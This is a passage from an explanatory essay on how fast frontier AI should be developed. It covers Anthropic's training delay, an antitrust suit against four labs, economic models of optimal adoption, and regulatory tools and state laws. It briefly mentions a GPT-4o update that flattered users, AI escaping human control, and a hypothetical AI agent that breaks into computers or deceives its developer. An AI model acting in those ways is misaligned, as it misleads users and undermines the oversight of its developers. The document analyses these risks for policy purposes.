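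Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made more careful estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). They cover how long each measure would delay two events, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. They are also medians of very wide ranges.

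By the same method, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept working, so they can begin the postponed training with better methods than they had in November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when the world faces a dangerous model.

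Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price can move for many reasons, and the shares had been volatile since Anthropic listed them on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Still, the rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do serious damage to the business.

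In OpenAI's statement, published the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it, but they didn't say where the first threshold should be or promise to stop there if other developers didn't.

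### When caution looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. In a typical cartel, producers agree to sell less so that prices rise. An agreement among AI companies to delay releasing models has a similar form, because customers get less, at least for a while, than they would have under competition.

In the two-firm example, an agreement to test raises both firms' profits by the same amount whether early releases would have harmed or helped the public. A judge who saw only the agreement and the profits couldn't tell which was true.

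On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's company) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They cite the employees' July statement as evidence of earlier coordination.

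The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous," as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation. The plaintiffs have a strong precedent in a 1978 case, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by saying that competition itself is dangerous.

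The facts are less favourable to the plaintiffs. They have to prove an agreement, and Musk's reply, "Dario is right," contains no limit or date. They also have to show that subscribers lost something, which Google's four new models make harder. The September statements are so vague that they are almost useless for safety, but that vagueness gives the companies a good legal defence. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to pass a particular score, which would be more useful for safety but would also look much more like a cartel's limit on output.

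The case is at an early stage. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and invoke arbitration. In November a judge refused to let it separate, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

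Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." A promise from the Justice Department not to sue wouldn't be enough, because private plaintiffs could still sue and claim three times their losses. Informal encouragement wouldn't be enough either, because the Supreme Court said in a 1940 case against oil companies that officials' tacit approval gave price-fixers no immunity. Companies would be safer with an exemption passed by Congress. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives a defence to companies that carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision, but the government would first have to decide that an agreement to pace AI development qualified.

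A law that made every company wait 60 days would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement. A company can also slow down on its own and say so publicly. Altman said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption to begin, and he was right about safety cases, auditors and OpenAI's own pauses. But a company that acts alone can't be sure its rivals will follow.

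### Who would write the rules?

Critics suspect that companies asking for regulation want to keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is supposed to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay. He said that regulating frontier companies, which can afford many lawyers, would let them write the rules and keep out later competitors.

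The worry that compliance costs would favor large companies is reasonable. If complying with a law cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with less than a thousandth of what it raised in November, while the same bill would bankrupt most start-ups. But Amodei's rules would apply to companies training frontier models, which already spend far more than that on computers. A company that makes videos with someone else's model wouldn't need an embedded evaluator. The burden would fall on the few newcomers trying to reach the frontier and on incumbents that now release models without asking permission.

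Amodei's proposals also leave out two protections that an established company would normally want. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, he opposes using federal law to stop states from going further in most areas, and he says that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. If Anthropic mainly wanted protection, it could have asked for both. But Amodei also supports tighter controls on exporting chips to China, which would weaken some of Anthropic's competitors as well as serve his stated aims.

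Le Pogam's second objection is that Amodei wrote pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could block it. This isn't quite accurate, because Amodei asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But he gave it only one sentence, and a law would need far more detail. An agency able to stop a training run could also delay one company to help another, or give way to a president who wanted a favour.

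### A delay outsiders can't see

Outsiders can see that a company hasn't released a model, but they can't as easily tell whether it has delayed training one, because they don't know when training would otherwise have started. A company waiting for a late shipment of chips could say it was delaying out of caution. To check Anthropic's account, outsiders would need its earlier schedule and a record of how it used its computers in November and December. For the 14-day rule, they would need logs of what the new model worked on and a way to tell safety research from research that also makes the next model more capable.

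Amodei offers embedded evaluators as the solution, and compares them to the supervisors some regulators station inside banks. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. In November, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR reported that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down, which suggests the evaluators weren't just repeating what the company wanted to hear.

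However, Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that audits will matter unless someone can act on a bad result. Evaluators inside these two companies can't tell either of them what Google is doing. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards."

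### Slower than China?

Trump rejected the calls to slow down. He said "whoever wins AI, wins," according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*, and he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a hoax. Chinese state media also disliked the plan, because Amodei wanted to hold back China's progress as well. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily's remark that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global."

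Fear of losing to China is a stronger argument against a long delay than a short one. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies waited six weeks, they would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. They would still be ahead, and might lose less of the lead if China's developers rely on copying American advances.

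But Amodei's figures create a problem for his plan. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. American companies can't slow down for a year or two and stay ahead if their lead is at most 12 months. They would need a longer lead, which Amodei hopes export controls will help preserve, or an agreement under which China slows down too. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on its developers.

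Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and so probably requires an international deal. He wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China's leaders refused a deal, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes companies can build AI safely.

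A serious drawback of Lifland's plan is that the United States might lose most or all of its lead if talks took nine months and then failed. Amodei's plan depends on solving the main safety problems within the time that lead allows. He gives reasons for thinking today's models are useful to study, but he doesn't show that a year will be enough. Lifland has the better case on the narrower question of whether the steps taken so far are large enough to matter much. Even by his generous estimate, 60 to 90 days of compulsory waiting would have only a few months' effect, and nobody has adopted such a wait.

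### Which game are they playing?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe something like an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it could trust the others to do so. Their complaint about competitive pressure is weak evidence for this, because a company that slows down alone also loses in a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in whether a company that is confident its rivals are holding back does the same or takes advantage of them.

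Anthropic's choice of 14 days for itself and 60 to 90 days for everyone fits either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a company might take a small step alone and wait to take a large one until it could rely on its rivals to join. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would also want a law that bound its rivals, and might take a small step first to make its request look sincere.

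Google's releases are the closest thing to a test of whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Google launched new models while OpenAI was dealing with a costly pause and Anthropic was preparing to postpone its training, as a company in a prisoner's dilemma would. But Google had no guarantee that the other two would keep waiting, and couldn't have known about Anthropic's delay unless Anthropic had told it. A company in an assurance game would also have released its models if it doubted that its rivals would wait.

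The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic fit neither game neatly, since both companies stopped some work without any assurance that rivals would stop too. The danger to each company may have made it worthwhile to stop for a few weeks after an accident, whatever its rivals did. Longer delays hurt a company more and protect outsiders more than the company, so its willingness to delay depends much more on what rivals do. The companies' statements suggest that longer delays are an assurance game, but their conduct so far is equally consistent with a prisoner's dilemma.

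Even in an assurance game, a company needs to trust each rival more when it has more rivals. In the earlier two-firm version, testing was the better choice only if each firm was at least 86% sure the other would hold back. Suppose a company has four rivals, believes each is 95% likely to hold back, and expects to lose as much if even one of them doesn't. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four hold back is about 81%, which is below the 86% threshold, so the company releases its model.

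## What pace would be best, and which rules could bring it about?

A law could hold all AI developers to the same pace, so they wouldn't have to guess what their rivals will do. Somebody would still have to choose that pace, and slower isn't always better, because delay also postpones any benefits of the technology. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out the best pace, and their answers range from launching immediately to never launching.

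### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector, such as banking or education, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, after which the new technology does more harm than good. Some sectors can then switch back, but others can't. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that can't get rid of chatbots even after finding that the chatbots harm learning.

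Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. The best plan is therefore to introduce the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and add the others as confidence grows. In the paper's illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. The table applies the paper's formula to two new technologies, one improving by 2.6% a year and the other by 3.8%, compared with 2% for the old one.

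| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Best share of sectors using the 2.6% technology | Best share using the 3.8% technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

After the first couple of decades, the better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. A better text generator, for example, writes more convincing disinformation. Most of the value of a fast-improving technology also lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. If the harm would be small compared with the benefits, the better technology should instead spread faster.

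Private firms adopt the technology too fast in this model because they count only part of the damage. If firms count damage of 4 as only 2, and damage of 5 as about 2.2, 92% of sectors will have adopted the 2.6% technology after 30 years, instead of 29%.

The decades in the table depend heavily on how long a disaster would take to become apparent, so they aren't a forecast for AI. If a disaster took two years on average to become apparent instead of 20, the 2.6% technology would be in every sector within 12 years under the same formula, compared with about 43.

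### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm becomes known over time, whether or not many people use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the Toronto economist Joshua Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disrupted education and lost jobs as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

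A simplified version of his model covers two years. Suppose a product brings benefits worth 10 a year but has a 40% chance of also doing harm worth 30 a year. It isn't worth releasing for a single year, because the average result is a loss of 2. But if everyone uses it in the first year, any harm becomes obvious and the regulator can withdraw it for the second. A harmless product then gains 20 over the two years and a harmful one loses 20, so the average result is a gain of 4, and the product is worth releasing partly to find out whether it is safe.

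If nobody can withdraw the product, a harmful one loses 40, and releasing it to everyone loses 4 on average. A partial release can still make sense if harm is a little less likely. With a 30% chance of harm, the best choice is to release the product to about 58% of users in the first year, and to everyone in the second if no harm has appeared. That gains 3 on average, compared with 2 for releasing it to everyone at once and 1 for waiting a year and then releasing it without knowing whether it is harmful.

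Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommended small-scale experiments rather than a pause, so that people can find harms while the damage can still be limited. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users, they noticed within days what the company's tests had missed, which supports Gans's argument. Social media is evidence against it, because two decades of mass use didn't settle how much harm it does. Society learns from using a technology only if somebody measures the effects and can act on them.

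### Extinction and the deaths that delay would cause

Neither model suits a danger that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) weighed that danger against economic growth. Suppose running advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer each year but carries a 1% chance each year of human extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and the best choice is to stop at once.

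At a risk of 1%, people should stop later, when they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses value faster, which is another standard assumption in economics, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration.

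In this calculation, people should accept more risk if AI also helps them live longer. Under the more cautious view of money, they should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, or up to 29% if AI also halved the death rate.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch AI far more capable than people, with longer life as the main benefit. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with a fatal disease deciding whether to have risky surgery. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would let them stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live for about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

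Waiting may be better still if safety research is reducing the risk. If the research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom calculates that people should wait about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. In both cases they launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because after that another year of research would save fewer people than would die during the wait.

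This calculation overstates the harm of a short wait. Bostrom's formula uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, which takes almost 11 years from a starting risk of 20%. The wait should be somewhat shorter, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

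Bostrom also counts only people already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse than the early deaths of one generation, and a much longer wait could be justified. He leaves that question aside and says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent."

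Bostrom suggests building the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it, often for some months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. His plan needs a developer that will stop when it has the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less careful developers or creating a powerful state apparatus to enforce the pause.

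| Model | Assumption that matters most | Best pace | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time reveals harm, and some sectors can't switch back | Slow at first, then faster | Harm that is small, or that appears only in use |
| Gans | Only use reveals harm | Fast, if the product can be withdrawn | A product that nobody can withdraw |
| Jones | Each year of AI carries the same risk of extinction | From no use at all to 40 years of it | A different value for extra money or longer life |
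| Bostrom | Only people alive today count | A short wait in most cases | Counting future generations, or a lower death rate |

These models don't support a single speed for all AI. A company can change a homework chatbot overnight, so it can learn from a limited release. Nobody can recall an AI model that people have already downloaded, so the argument for waiting before releasing one is stronger, provided researchers use the time to learn something.

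### Making the developer pay

Suppose a developer can launch a product now or test it for six months first. Launching now earns it an extra $100 million but has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm to outsiders, which testing would prevent. The average harm is $200 million, so testing is better for society. The table shows what the developer would choose under different rules.

| Rule | Average cost to the developer of launching now | Its choice |
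|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Launch |
| It must pay for all the harm | $200 million | Test |
| It must pay, but owns only $600 million | $60 million | Launch |
| It must pay, but victims win only four cases in ten | $80 million | Launch |
| It must insure against all the harm | $200 million | Test |

Liability requires the least foresight from the government. A court judges the harm after it happens, and the developer, which knows its product best, decides how much care to take. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that in many scenarios liability does better than restrictions imposed in advance. As in the two-firm example, the payments don't have to cover all the harm. Here the developer will test if it expects to pay more than $100 million on average.

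The table shows two ways liability can fail. A firm can't pay more than it owns, and victims can't always prove what hurt them. Courts can make up for the second problem by awarding extra damages when victims win. They can't do much about delay, because a manager who expects a verdict in 15 years may have left the company by then. Liability would also fail after a disaster that killed everyone, since no court would be left to award damages.

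If a firm causes more damage than it can pay for, compulsory insurance helps because the insurer pays the rest. An insurer that charged $200 million to cover an untested product and much less for a tested one would also give the developer a reason to test. But insurers set prices from past losses, and a new kind of AI has none. They also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, but thousands of businesses may use the same model and suffer from the same flaw on the same day. Governments have helped when private insurers couldn't cover a risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear plants to buy insurance but also caps the industry's liability, which leaves the public to bear part of the largest losses.

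A tax makes the developer pay before any harm occurs, so it doesn't depend on victims winning in court, but the government has to estimate the harm in advance. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate the ideal tax as the expected damage that a firm would otherwise ignore. In their illustration with the 2.6% technology, the tax in the most dangerous sector, where a disaster would do damage worth five times output, starts at 99% of output and falls to 16% after 40 years without a disaster. In a sector where the damage would be twice output, the tax starts at 21%.

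Few governments could set such different rates with any confidence, and a single rate would delay all sectors without changing which of them goes first. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for a social media company. That company would adopt the technology early under any uniform tax. They suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record of safety, while leaving other sectors free to use it.

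### Controlling the release

Approval before release requires the developer to produce evidence of safety, as Frances Kelsey required of the company selling thalidomide. In the example, the developer can no longer earn $100 million by skipping the tests. The regulator must know what evidence would be enough, which is easier for a tool that reads X-rays than for a chatbot that people use for homework, legal advice and companionship. Approval can also fail if it keeps useful products from people who need them, or if the regulator relies too much on the company's own staff, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. If approval is required only for public release, it does not prevent accidents during testing.

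Regulators also depend on developers for information. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that the scientists and private laboratories best placed to learn about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little reason to report honestly. It analyses a quota, which lets a developer respond freely to what it learns, up to a fixed limit, so that the regulator doesn't need to believe everything the developer reports.

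In a staged release, a developer makes a product available to more people in steps. If the product seriously injures one user in 10,000, a first stage of 30,000 people would result in about three injuries, compared with 90,000 if the developer released it to all of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at once. The developer still earns something during each stage, so it loses less than it would under a ban.

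The regulator has to decide how large each stage should be and what conditions must be met before the next one begins. OpenAI tested its flattering update on a small group first and released it more widely because the group liked it. Staged release also misses harms that take years to appear or that appear only when nearly everyone uses a product, such as the loneliness of being the last student without an account. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the first stage must be limited to people the developer has good reason to trust.

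A mandatory waiting period, like the one Anthropic has proposed, removes the reward for hurrying. If every developer must wait six months before launching, none loses sales by using that time to test. The regulator needs to know little about the product, but must be able to tell when it is finished, because the waiting period starts then. Developers might split a large advance into small updates that each escape the rule. They might also wait without testing, since the rule doesn't require tests.

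Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a theoretical argument for simple limits of this kind. In their model, a firm learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and may not care about all the harm it does to others. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the firm learns or what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that limiting the firm's speed gives the regulator the best guarantee against the worst case. Such a limit won't give the best result in every case, because one strict enough for a dangerous technology will also hold back a harmless one.

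### Helping society absorb more

All of these rules act on the developer. Governments can also narrow the gap by making society harder to hurt. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation and define it as reducing the harm from AI without changing which systems exist or who can get them. Similarly, speed limits and safety campaigns in Britain helped reduce the number of pedestrians killed by cars while people kept their cars.

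Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later another company said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. A government can watch a handful of large developers, but if thousands of small ones can build a dangerous system, watching them all becomes impractical and intrusive. Restrictions on the best models may therefore only delay the spread of dangerous systems, and the delay does little good unless somebody uses it to prepare.

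They divide adaptation into three steps and illustrate them with a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example by keeping employees' contact details private. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff and letting very few people see sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example by planting false documents among the real ones so that buyers can't trust what the criminal sells.

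Measures that are weak on their own can work well together. Suppose criminals would make 1,000 such attempts, each of which would cost a company $1 million if nothing were done. If avoidance prevents half of them, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed, the total loss falls from $1 billion to $50 million.

But 100 of the attempts still succeed. That is tolerable for fraud, but it would be a catastrophe if each attempt were the release of a deadly virus. Adaptation suits frequent, limited and repairable harms, because people can learn from the early cases, but it works much less well when a harm is rare, enormous or irreversible. Vaccines and checks on who orders synthetic DNA would still reduce the danger of an epidemic, but they would need to be in place before the first attack. If AI escaped human control completely, there might be no chance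 to fix anything.

One way to prepare is to build protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, an approach Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview followed a similar order. This order helps only if defenders act in time. Companies tend to invest too little in protection because it benefits many people who don't pay for it. Governments can make up the difference by funding it, as they do with vaccination.

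Better adaptation also makes the best pace faster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, half of the sectors would be unable to give up the technology after a disaster, and the best plan would put the 2.6% technology in every sector after about 43 years. If only a tenth of sectors were unable to give it up, the best plan would do so after about 22 years. Faster adoption is safer when schools keep teachers able to work without AI and hospitals can return to paper records for a week.

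Monitoring has a similar effect because it reveals harm sooner. It needs officials who understand the technology and can examine it themselves. Recruiting and training them takes years. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build this capacity now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Either way, skilled staff can help a government write a strict rule, relax one or decide that it doesn't need one.

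### What American states now require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest oversight. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

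New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois has also passed a law of this kind.

These laws mainly give the public and the government information. That can strengthen the other instruments, because a court can compare a company's published plan with what the company did, and insurers could use incident reports to set prices. The laws also make it illegal for a company to ignore its own plan. But the company writes the plan, and in California it can weaken the plan later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause.

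California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters millions of people or makes them dependent, although a separate California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count, unless it deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

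The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, at the revenue rate Reuters reported for the end of July 2026.

Neither the California nor the New York law requires developers to get approval or wait before releasing a model, carry insurance, or compensate victims. New York came closest to a rule that could have stopped a release. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that ban in amendments negotiated with the governor.
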